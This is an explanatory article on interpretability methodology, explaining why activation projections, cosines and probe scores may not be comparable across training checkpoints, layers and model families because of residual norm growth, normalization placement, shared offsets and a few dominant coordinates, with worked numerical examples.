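# Comparing activation measurements across training checkpoints, layers and model families

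## What do activation metrics measure, and when are two readings comparable?

A large language model converts text into vectors, long lists of numbers called activations, and computes the next word from them. Researchers can record these vectors while the model runs and reduce them to a single number, called an activation metric, intended to show how strongly a concept such as sadness or falsehood features in the processing at that moment. Many studies compare the same metric between two models, or in one model before and after a stage of training, and treat the difference as evidence of what the training did.

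Researchers have used these comparisons to study how training changes a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, argue that the training which turned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant also made its represented emotions gloomier and less excitable. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, concluded that such training leaves a model's internal representation of truth largely alone but changes its representation of refusal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" across stages of pretraining. All three comparisons assume that a number means the same thing in one model as in another. Whether it does depends on how the models work.

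### The residual stream and its normalization

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of *d* numbers. In a small research model *d* may be 1,280; in larger models it runs to several thousand. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it:

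$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The layer's attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and outputs $a_\ell$, and its feed-forward block works on each position separately and outputs $m_\ell$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture this way. The running sum $h_\ell$ is the residual stream, and its length at a given layer and token, $\lVert h_\ell \rVert$, is the residual norm. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the next-token probabilities.

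Information flows only forward through the text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that when a prompt presents a passage and then asks about it, the answer comes from the state at the last position, and anything about the passage has to reach that position through attention. Every reading is therefore specific to a layer and a token position. Two readings taken at different layers or positions may differ for that reason alone.

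Before each block, modern models rescale the stream. The older method is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the *d* coordinates of that one vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version, RMSNorm, which drops the subtraction of the mean:

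$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

Meta's Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square. Multiplying the vector by a positive factor multiplies its root mean square by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the output stays the same, but shifting the vector changes the output.

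Raw activation magnitudes can differ between two models that make the same predictions. If we double the token embeddings and the output weights of every block in a model with RMSNorm, and leave the unembedding unchanged, every vector in the residual stream doubles in length. Each block still receives the same input because the normalization cancels the doubling, and the final normalization before the unembedding keeps the predictions the same. This ignores a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Real training doesn't scale weights this uniformly, but it does change residual norms, which also vary with depth and architecture.

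### Checkpoints, base models and families

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in its training. Some developers release many of them. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) saves one at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 for a single model. Most comparisons are between two checkpoints, the base model and the post-trained model. The base model comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The post-trained model is trained further, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and then optimization toward preferred answers or rewards.

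To measure what post-training changed, a researcher needs the checkpoint it started from, which may not be the one released as "base". *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices in checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. The instruction-tuned model closely resembled the final checkpoint of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, but its similarity to the main released base checkpoint was near zero. A researcher who compared the releases labelled "base" and "instruct" would have attributed to post-training differences that arose elsewhere.

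Models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe form a family. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, has members from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Different sizes are trained separately, with no common starting point, and often differ in *d* as well. A post-trained model, by contrast, inherits its base model's coordinates because it starts from the base's weights.

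### Concept directions and four ways of using them

Most metrics start from a concept direction, a vector in activation space taken to represent the concept. The usual recipe is a difference of class means. Collect inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, record the activation for each at the same layer and position, average within each class, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

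Du and colleagues built a truth direction from simple true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where their earlier tests had found the strongest signal. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) calls this the simplest possible estimator of a separating direction, since it requires no optimization. However, the vector reflects everything that differs on average between the two sets of inputs, so if the true statements happen to name more famous cities, it will reflect fame as well as truth.

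Dividing $v$ by its own length gives the unit vector $\hat{v}$. The projection of an activation is then

$$p = h \cdot \hat{v}$$

and tells how far the activation extends along the direction, in the raw units of that model's residual stream. The cosine divides the projection by the length of the activation:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot \hat{v}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely the activation points along the direction, whatever its length.

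A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activation. In its commonest form the score is

$$s = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

a number between 0 and 1, with weights $w$ and a bias $b$ fitted to labelled examples. (The difference of means can itself serve as $w$, which is how Du and colleagues classified statements as true or false.) The bias fixes where "no" turns into "yes". If the activations doubled in length and the probe stayed the same, $w \cdot h$ would double and $b$ would not, so some inputs could change sides without any change in the direction of their activations.

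Projection, cosine and probe score are all passive observations. Steering intervenes. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the stream, $h' = h + \alpha\hat{v}$, lets the model continue from there, and records what happens to the output:

$$\text{effect} = y(h + \alpha\hat{v}) - y(h)$$

Studies differ in the output measure $y$ they use. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered with directions for concepts such as Paris and measured the change in the log-probability of Paris-related tokens relative to that of Tokyo-related ones. Du and colleagues added or subtracted their truth direction at its full length and expressed the change in the balance between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" as a share of the largest change possible. Results on two such scales cannot be converted into one another.

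The observational metrics show that information is linearly separable, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on the truth of negated statements. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in all of them, but several base models did not use it in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers, but someone who looked only at the probe scores would have concluded that it had almost no effect here.

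Published figures are also nearly always averages over a chosen set of prompts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) therefore argues that a reading of a model's neurons counts as a measurement only if it comes with a declared population of inputs, a stated unit, and evidence that the number reflects the model's response rather than an artefact of the prompts or the arithmetic. For comparisons between checkpoints, it also requires the smallest change the method can detect. Wilam wrote these requirements for single neurons, but they seem just as reasonable for directions in the residual stream.

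### Same unit, same zero, same thing

Even when two readings come from the same layer, token position and prompts, three more conditions must hold before we can learn anything about training from their difference. Thermometers can fail to meet each of these conditions.

**Two readings need the same unit to be comparable.** A bath that warms by 10 degrees Celsius also warms by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, so two thermometers can give different numbers for the same change. The doubled model described above shows the same problem with activations, and it also occurs in practice. In the Qwen3 models, Wu and colleagues found that the size of a raw difference-of-means vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size. Adding one unit of the vector therefore changed the residual stream more than twice as much, relative to its norm, in one model as in another. With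 raw units, a fixed layer and a simple output measure, larger models appeared easier to steer. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend.

Two readings need the same zero point to be directly comparable. Celsius and kelvin have degrees of equal size but different zeros, so 20 °C is 293 K. The choice of zero also determines whether ratios make sense. Water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is only the point where water freezes. Ratios of projections have the same problem, because a projection of zero means only that the activation is perpendicular to the direction, and prompts unrelated to the concept may well score above or below zero.

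Researchers often deal with this by subtracting a baseline. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model), Anthropic compared emotion readings across several models on questions about their own circumstances, after subtracting each model's readings on plain factual questions. It then compared the results with readings on prompts from distressed users. Mythos Preview's sadness readings were clearly lower on questions about itself than on the distress prompts, while for most other models the two were similar. This difference could have come from a change in the response to distressed users, so Anthropic added a third set of prompts, demanding tasks. That comparison suggested that the change was in the readings on questions about the model itself. Training can also shift the baseline, since it comes from the same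 model as the reading.

Two readings along a concept direction are comparable only if the direction tracks the same concept in both. A correctly calibrated thermometer with its bulb wrapped in wet cloth responds to humidity as well as heat, because evaporation cools it more in dry air, so comparing it with a dry thermometer would mix up the two. Concept directions can have the same problem if training changes what they represent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probe directions for whether a prompt looks like a test, fitted separately at each training stage of Ai2's Olmo models. The directions were practically identical among the post-trained stages, with cosines of at least 0.998. Between the base model and the post-trained stages, the cosine was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model, an angle of about 44 degrees, and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It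 is therefore debatable whether the base model's direction and the later ones track the same concept. In their comparison of emotions in Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues used a single set of directions for both models, and they state as an assumption that these directions kept their meaning.

Models with no common starting point are harder to compare, because nothing makes their coordinates correspond. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model and adjusted every weight matrix to match. The model's performance barely changed. But a direction copied number by number from the original model into the rotated one would have pointed somewhere unrelated.

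### A worked case: two checkpoints, one direction

A researcher might want to know whether post-training changed how strongly a model represents an emotion. She could project activations onto one unit-length concept direction, at the same layer and token position, in an earlier checkpoint, A, and a later one, B. Half of her prompts would be emotionally charged and half neutral.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
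|---|---|---|
| Mean residual norm | 50 | 100 |
| Mean projection, charged prompts | 6 | 13 |
| Mean projection, neutral prompts | 4 | 9 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 2 | 4 |

The naive reading uses only the second row. The projection on charged prompts rose from 6 at checkpoint A to 13 at checkpoint B, a factor of almost 2.2, so the researcher reports that training more than doubled the model's representation of the emotion. The gap between charged and neutral prompts also appears to double, from 2 to 4.

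The rest of the table gives her reason to hesitate. On neutral prompts, where there should be little emotion to represent, the projection rose from 4 to 9, a larger proportional increase than on the charged prompts. The residual norm and the spread within each class also doubled. The unit may have changed, the zero point may have moved, the direction may now represent something slightly different, or the model may really represent the emotion more strongly than before. The raw projections are compatible with any one of these explanations, or several at once.

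## How do activation norms vary with depth, training and architecture?

The residual norm doubled between two checkpoints in the worked case. Differences of that size are common between layers of a single model and between model families, and the first token in a prompt can have a far larger norm than the other tokens. There is less evidence about differences between checkpoints, and much of it concerns weights rather than activations.

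### Growth over layers

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, and recorded the residual norm after every layer. The norm rose by about 4.5% per layer, excluding the first token, which behaved differently. This steady growth ran only from about layer 5 to layer 41, which accounts for a factor of 4.9. If the same rate held over all 48 layers, the norm would grow by a factor of $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$, and an activation that kept the same cosine with a concept direction would end with a projection about eight times larger.

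GPT2-XL is a pre-norm model, as are most later ones: the normalization sits at the entrance of each block, and nothing normalizes the stream itself until the very end. To see what this does to the norm, take a stream vector $h$ and the vector $f$ that a block adds to it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) starts from the identity

$$\lVert h + f \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\, h \cdot f + \lVert f \rVert^2$$

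The block computes $f$ from the normalized stream, so the length of $f$ does not depend on the length of $h$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that all blocks write vectors of the same expected length before training. If these vectors also point in unrelated directions, the middle term is close to zero and each block adds the same amount to the squared norm. Suppose the token embedding and each of the 96 block outputs in a 48-layer model have length 1. The squared norm then ends at 97 and the norm at about 9.8. The first layer lengthens the stream by 73%, while the last lengthens it by only 1%.

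That is growth with the square root of depth. For the stream to grow by a constant percentage per layer, later blocks must write longer vectors. For 4.5% growth, a layer's output must be about 30% as long as the stream if it is at right angles to it, but only 4.5% as long if it is parallel. A block's normalized input doesn't contain the stream's length, so the learned weights are the obvious source of the increase. Heimersheim and Turner found signs of this in both types of block. Attention weights grew with depth at about the same rate as attention outputs, and later feed-forward blocks returned longer outputs when given random vectors of a fixed size.

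It is less clear why training would produce such weights. They favoured the explanation that features are hard to delete. To remove a feature from the stream, a block would have to write its exact negative, and it has no direct way to determine how long that negative must be. Writing each new feature 4.5% longer is easier, and it makes older features smaller by comparison.

One commenter objected that the evidence about weights explained how the norm grows but not why, and the authors agreed that they could only guess at the reason. Another thought exponential growth was natural in any system that applies one step after another, for the same reason that gradients vanish or explode in deep networks. The authors replied that pre-norm models largely avoid vanishing gradients. A third suggested that gradient descent mainly changes the last layers, but gave up the supporting simulation when its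 curve turned out not to be exponential. The post also reported an awkward result, that the norm fell near the end in some models from the research group EleutherAI. A commenter noticed that the falls all came in the last two layers and suspected the different tokenizer, but if a model can shorten its stream at all, cancellation must be possible.

Later work makes cancellation look fairly common. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine was negative over much of the first half of the network, meaning that layers partly erased what was there, and turned positive around the middle. The norm still rose rapidly with depth. The identity above shows that an update that partly opposes the stream still increases its norm if the update is large enough. Heimersheim and Turner had exact deletion in mind, not partial erasure,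 so their explanation could still hold, though it has less support than it did in 2023.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that the growth has a different purpose, which is to encode depth so that blocks can coordinate what they read and write. The network learns this code through the gains $\gamma$ of its RMSNorm layers. This would fit a correction that Heimersheim and Turner made to their post. They had thought the growth was penalized because most training includes weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, but then learned that developers often exempt the normalization gains from it. No experiment has yet decided between the two purposes, and both could be right.

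Activation norms grow with depth at different rates in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grows by an average factor of 1.11 per layer in GPT-2 small, 1.08 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 1.33 in Qwen3-8B-Base. At the Qwen3 rate, the norm doubles in under three layers. Total growth over the layers analysed was 4.3-fold, 1.5-fold and 4.4-fold respectively, but the number of layers evidently differed between models, so the per-layer rates are the better comparison.

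Absolute norms also differ between families. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the mean norm on arithmetic prompts at five layers of GPT-J, Pythia and a Llama model. Across these layers, the norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each layer, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times those in Llama, so a raw projection of 5 might be substantial in Llama and negligible in GPT-J. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* reports even larger growth, from 9 to 942 in Llama-3.2-1B, but I would not rely on this figure because the paper assigns the last reading to layer 31 of a model that has only 16 layers.

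### Where the normalization sits

The original Transformer of 2017 used the post-norm arrangement, which normalizes the sum after each block has written to the stream:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{Norm}(h + f(h))$$

With RMSNorm and all gains equal to 1, the normalized vector always has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 when $d$ is 4,096. If a block's output lengthens the vector, the normalization that follows removes the added length. Only the gains can change the norm from layer to layer, so the norm cannot accumulate.

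Developers gave up post-norm because it weakens the training signal as it passes back through the layers. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise similar models with post-norm and pre-norm. At 1.5 billion parameters, the post-norm models ended with an average loss of 5.38, compared with 3.29 for pre-norm (lower is better).

They also tested a third option, which they named Peri-LN, with a normalization on both sides of the block:

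$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{Norm}(f(\text{Norm}(h)))$$

The stream still accumulates, but each block's output gains now determine the length of the vector it writes. If that length is the same in every block and the outputs are unrelated, the variance of the stream rises by a constant amount per block rather than a constant percentage. The gains are learned, so later blocks can still write longer vectors than earlier ones, and in Kim and colleagues' runs the gains did diverge with depth. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use this arrangement, called Peri-LN. The low growth rate in Gemma-2-2B is what one would expect from it, but a single model isn't enough to separate the effect of the placement from that of Gemma's other differences.

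Ai2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use a variant called reordered norm. It normalizes the output of each block and, inside attention, the queries and keys (the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which), but not the input to the block. Kim and colleagues found that this performs about as well as their own version. It matters for measurement because the feed-forward block receives the stream at its full length. A longer input changes the relative strengths of the neurons' responses as well as their overall size, and normalizing the output removes only the change in size. So the length of the stream can affect the computation in OLMo 2 in a way that it cannot in a pre-norm model. This is relevant to research on checkpoints, much of which relies on the OLMo family.

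Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, derived limits on growth for trained models. They treated training as a problem in optimal control, with layers in the role of time steps. Without weight decay, the optimal solution for a pre-norm model can be arbitrarily large. With weight decay, they proved that

$$\text{MA}(X_D) \le \frac{(1 + C(\lambda))^D}{\sqrt{nd}}\, \lVert X_0 \rVert_F$$

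Here $X_0$ holds the embeddings of $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each, $\lVert X_0 \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, $X_D$ is the stream after $D$ layers, MA is the mean absolute value of the entries, and $C(\lambda)$ is a constant that depends on the strength $\lambda$ of the weight decay. For Peri-LN they obtained

$$\text{MA}(X_D) \le \frac{\lVert X_0 \rVert_F}{\sqrt{nd}} + 2D(\gamma_{\max} + \beta_{\max})$$

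where $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the largest gain and shift in the output normalizations. The first limit rises exponentially with depth and the second only in proportion to it.

Both results are upper bounds. A pre-norm model whose residual stream norm never grew would satisfy the exponential bound just as GPT2-XL does, so the theorem allows exponential growth but doesn't show that it occurs in any model. The evidence for that growth comes from measurements. The Peri-LN bound is a worst case in which every block adds a vector in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the norm would grow only with the square root of depth.

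### Growth over training

Everything so far concerns successive layers of one finished model. Whether the norm at a fixed layer changes between training checkpoints is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. When a commenter referred Heimersheim and Turner to earlier work on norm growth, they replied that it was about training steps, not layers.

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) followed Google's T5-base through 104 checkpoints. They found that the norm of all the weights, taken as one vector, grew with the square root of the number of training steps, and that weights grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones. They also trained small pre-norm and post-norm models, and the weights grew in every one. Growing weights do not by themselves imply growing activations, however. In a post-norm model,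 normalization follows each residual addition, so larger block weights cannot increase the norm of the residual stream.

Studies of newer models have confirmed that weights grow during training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows this growth in the input, hidden and output layers of OLMo-2-1B. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) examines eight checkpoints of Pythia-1B, from the first training step to the last, and finds that the norm of the first feed-forward matrix rose by about 36%.

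The most direct evidence on activations comes from Kim and colleagues, who recorded the residual stream on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text as their models trained. In the pre-norm models, its variance rose roughly linearly with depth at initialization. During training, this growth became exponential and reached very large values. The variance stayed nearly flat in the post-norm models and fluctuated moderately in the Peri-LN models. The same pattern held at 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters. These runs covered 30 billion tokens, compared with about 5 trillion for OLMo 2 13B, so they show how the growth begins but not whether it continues, levels off or reverses over a full training run.

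Quantities related to the norm sometimes reverse direction during training. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) computed the mean of the hidden states on fixed inputs for checkpoints of Pythia-410M, OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B. In representative layers, the mean overshot and then fell back or changed direction, at different times in different models. The mean affects where zero lies for a projection. A researcher who compared only an early checkpoint with a late one could miss a large temporary change in between.

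The number of training updates seems to matter as well as the amount of text. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) measured how far each layer moves the hidden state and calculated a jump rate for the final layer. In Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, this rate rose steadily with the number of updates. Two 170-million-parameter models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one with 20,000 updates and the other with 200,000, and their jump rates were 1.93 and 7.24 respectively. The final layers of two checkpoints may therefore not be comparable even if both were trained on the same amount of text.

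These experiments track the residual norm only during pretraining, not through the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They therefore give no typical figure for correcting a comparison between base and assistant models, so a researcher has to measure the norm in the models being compared.

### Differences between tokens at one layer

An average norm can hide large variation between tokens. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this coefficient for seven models, measured three quarters of the way through the layers and averaged over ten collections of text ranging from news to code.

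| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

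The last column is so high mainly because of the first few tokens. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token serves as an attention sink, a position that attracts attention by default. Its norm can be enormous because a few of its coordinates are huge (these are called massive activations). One such token can dominate the statistic. If 99 tokens in a prompt have norm 10 and the first has norm 500, the coefficient of variation is about 330%. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found a 310-fold spike at the first position in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding the special token that the tokenizer places there changed the paper's main result for the model, a shortfall from a reference value, from 24% to 41%. Two studies can therefore disagree about the same model because they treat the first token differently.

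At the last prompt token, Llama and Qwen norms vary by less than 10%. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for each layer at the last token of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the first three layers, norms varied by 1.7% to 8.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.8% to 3.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they varied by 2.2% to 14.6%.

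Measurements of how much activation norms vary in Gemma 2 disagree, and norm placement alone does not explain why. Aparin and Gaintseva found a coefficient of variation of 51% in Gemma-2-9B-it on TruthfulQA, and across their ten datasets it ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. They attribute this to a "post-norm architecture", but Gemma 2 normalizes both before and after each block, and norms in a true post-norm stream would vary less. Dalili and colleagues found no more than 12.8% in any layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has the same arrangement. The two experiments differed in model size and in which token they read, and either difference might explain the gap.

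The table compares a base model with its post-trained version only for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' coefficients of variation are nearly the same at the last prompt token, but on generated text the base model's is about seven times as large. Aparin and Gaintseva describe the base model as less stable when it generates freely, but the two models were also writing different text. This is a reason for studies of post-training to measure norms on a fixed prompt, or on the same text fed to both models. Even then, similar coefficients do not mean similar norms, because doubling every norm would double both the standard deviation and the mean and leave the coefficient unchanged.

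### Why a block can ignore a length that a projection registers

RMSNorm cancels any positive rescaling of its input, so a block in a pre-norm model writes the same vector when the residual stream grows longer without changing direction, but a projection of the raw stream grows in proportion to its length. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared probes for grammatical structure on the raw stream with probes on the normalized stream that the next block receives. At their best layers, the two recovered 77.6% and 77.4% of the grammatical links between words. They differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the raw norms grew sharply.

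Length still has some effect, however. The block writes the same vector $f$, but adding it to a longer stream changes the stream's direction less. An update of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 50 turns the stream by about 11 degrees. If the stream has length 100, the same update turns it by less than 6. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as an implicit inhibitor, since a layer can write a sizeable vector and still change very little. The same is true of steering vectors, so their strength has to be judged relative to the residual norm. The doubled model in the earlier example avoided this effect only because every block's output doubled along with the stream.

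An activation's length also matters during training. Doubling the input to a normalization layer halves the gradient that passes back through it, because the same change rotates a longer vector less. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude as having almost no effect on the forward pass but a significant effect on the backward pass. The norm can therefore change during training for reasons unrelated to any concept a researcher might be measuring.

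In the worked case, if every activation had doubled in length between checkpoints A and B without changing direction, the mean projection would have risen from 6 to 12 on charged prompts and from 4 to 8 on neutral prompts. The researcher observed 13 and 9. Both are one unit higher than doubling alone would produce, which suggests a shift common to both kinds of prompt more than a stronger response to emotion.

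## Why do shared offsets and a few very large coordinates distort comparisons?

In the worked case, doubling left one extra unit unexplained. That unit could come from an offset, which is a vector that every activation contains regardless of the input. If training changes the offset, every projection can shift as a result. Offsets also raise the cosine between activations of unrelated inputs, and a single coordinate with an extremely large value can do the same. Dividing each activation by its length doesn't fix either problem.

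### Anisotropy and the shared offset

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled random words from unrelated sentences and averaged the cosines between their activations at each layer of three early language models. If activations pointed equally in all directions, this average would be 0. In the 12-layer GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply and came close to 1 in the last layer. This tendency to point the same way is anisotropy, and its usual measure is the expected cosine between activations of unrelated inputs:

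$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(h(x), h(y))\right]$$

A cosine is hard to interpret without the average cosine between random words as a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In a space with no anisotropy, this would mean the model represents the word almost identically in every sentence. But if random pairs of words average 0.99, two uses of the same word are, on average, less alike than two words picked at random.

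A simple model shows how an offset produces such values. Let each activation be $h = m + e$, where $m$ is the same for every input and $e$ is noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ independent coordinates. For two unrelated inputs,

$$h \cdot h' = \lVert m \rVert^2 + m \cdot e' + m \cdot e + e \cdot e'$$

The last three terms average zero. The squared length of each activation averages $\lVert m \rVert^2 + d s^2$ and, when $d$ is large, stays close to that value. The expected cosine is therefore

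$$A \approx \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + d s^2}$$

which is the offset's share of the squared length. Take $d$ = 4,096 and $s$ = 1. An offset of length 64 gives 4,096 / 8,192 = 0.5, although in each coordinate it is typically no larger than the noise. If the offset grows to 128 by a later checkpoint, the expected cosine rises to 16,384 / 20,480 = 0.8. The inputs are as unrelated as before.

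If the noise parts of two related prompts have a cosine of 0.2 at both checkpoints, their full activations have a cosine of 0.60 at the first checkpoint and 0.84 at the second. A researcher who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that training had made the prompts more alike. Subtracting the baseline, as Ethayarajh did at each layer, leaves 0.10 and 0.04, which wrongly suggests that training made them less alike. The subtraction corrects the zero point but not the scale, because the offset also multiplies the differences between pairs' cosines by $1 - A$.

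Centring corrects both by subtracting the average activation over a reference set of inputs from each activation. This removes $m$ and leaves $e$. Unrelated pairs then have an average cosine of 0, and the related pair has a cosine of 0.2 at both checkpoints.

An offset affects concept directions differently. It cancels out of a difference of class means, since both means contain it, but it stays in the projection:

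$$h \cdot \hat{v} = m \cdot \hat{v} + e \cdot \hat{v}$$

If $m \cdot \hat{v}$ changes during training, the projections of charged and neutral prompts onto $\hat{v}$ shift by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. This shared shift is the pattern left over in the worked case. The cosine with $\hat{v}$ is less robust because a longer offset lengthens every activation, which also shrinks the gap between the cosines.

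Some researchers define isotropy, the absence of anisotropy, using covariance instead of cosines. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), a distribution is isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, meaning that all coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Covariance doesn't depend on the mean, so the example above is isotropic by this definition even when random pairs have a cosine of 0.8. Researchers can therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about whether a model is anisotropic, because they define the term differently.

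Anisotropy also differs greatly between models and layers, so a cosine that would be unusual in one can be ordinary in another. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, in six recent models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the model with the next highest level. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the average cosine between randomly chosen words jumped at the second layer of every Llama model tested and then fell.

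### When a few coordinates determine the cosine

The simple model spreads the offset over all coordinates. In real models, much of it can sit in one or two. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this by writing the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia to get each coordinate's contribution to the anisotropy. They then deleted the coordinate with the largest contribution, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can account for. The table includes two older systems, Word2Vec and GloVe, that give each word one fixed vector.

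| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$ after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 0.99 |

In each transformer in the table, one of the 768 coordinates contributes most of the average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

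The largest coordinate in GPT-2 supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but deleting it barely changes which pairs look similar, because it is fairly constant and works like an offset. BERT's largest coordinate varies a great deal between tokens, and deleting it almost completely reorders the pairs. Centring removes a coordinate's mean but leaves its variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three high-variance coordinates still determined the cosines. Deleting three coordinates from the last layer of GPT-2, rather than one, lowers $r^2$ to 0.23. Standardization, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked better but has its own drawbacks.

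Giving these coordinates so much weight in the cosine might be justified if the models relied on them heavily. One study tested this by setting single coordinates to zero and measuring how far the predicted word probabilities moved. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between influence on the cosine and influence on the predictions was milder. Many of the dominant coordinates responded to full stops or to the first position in the text, so a cosine between two passages may partly reflect their punctuation.

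This had already misled research on layers. Earlier studies had found that cosines from the last layers of such models agreed poorly with human ratings of word similarity, and some researchers concluded that late layers lose word meaning and specialize in prediction. The poor agreement came from a few coordinates, and after standardization the late layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

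### Is anisotropy inherent to self-attention?

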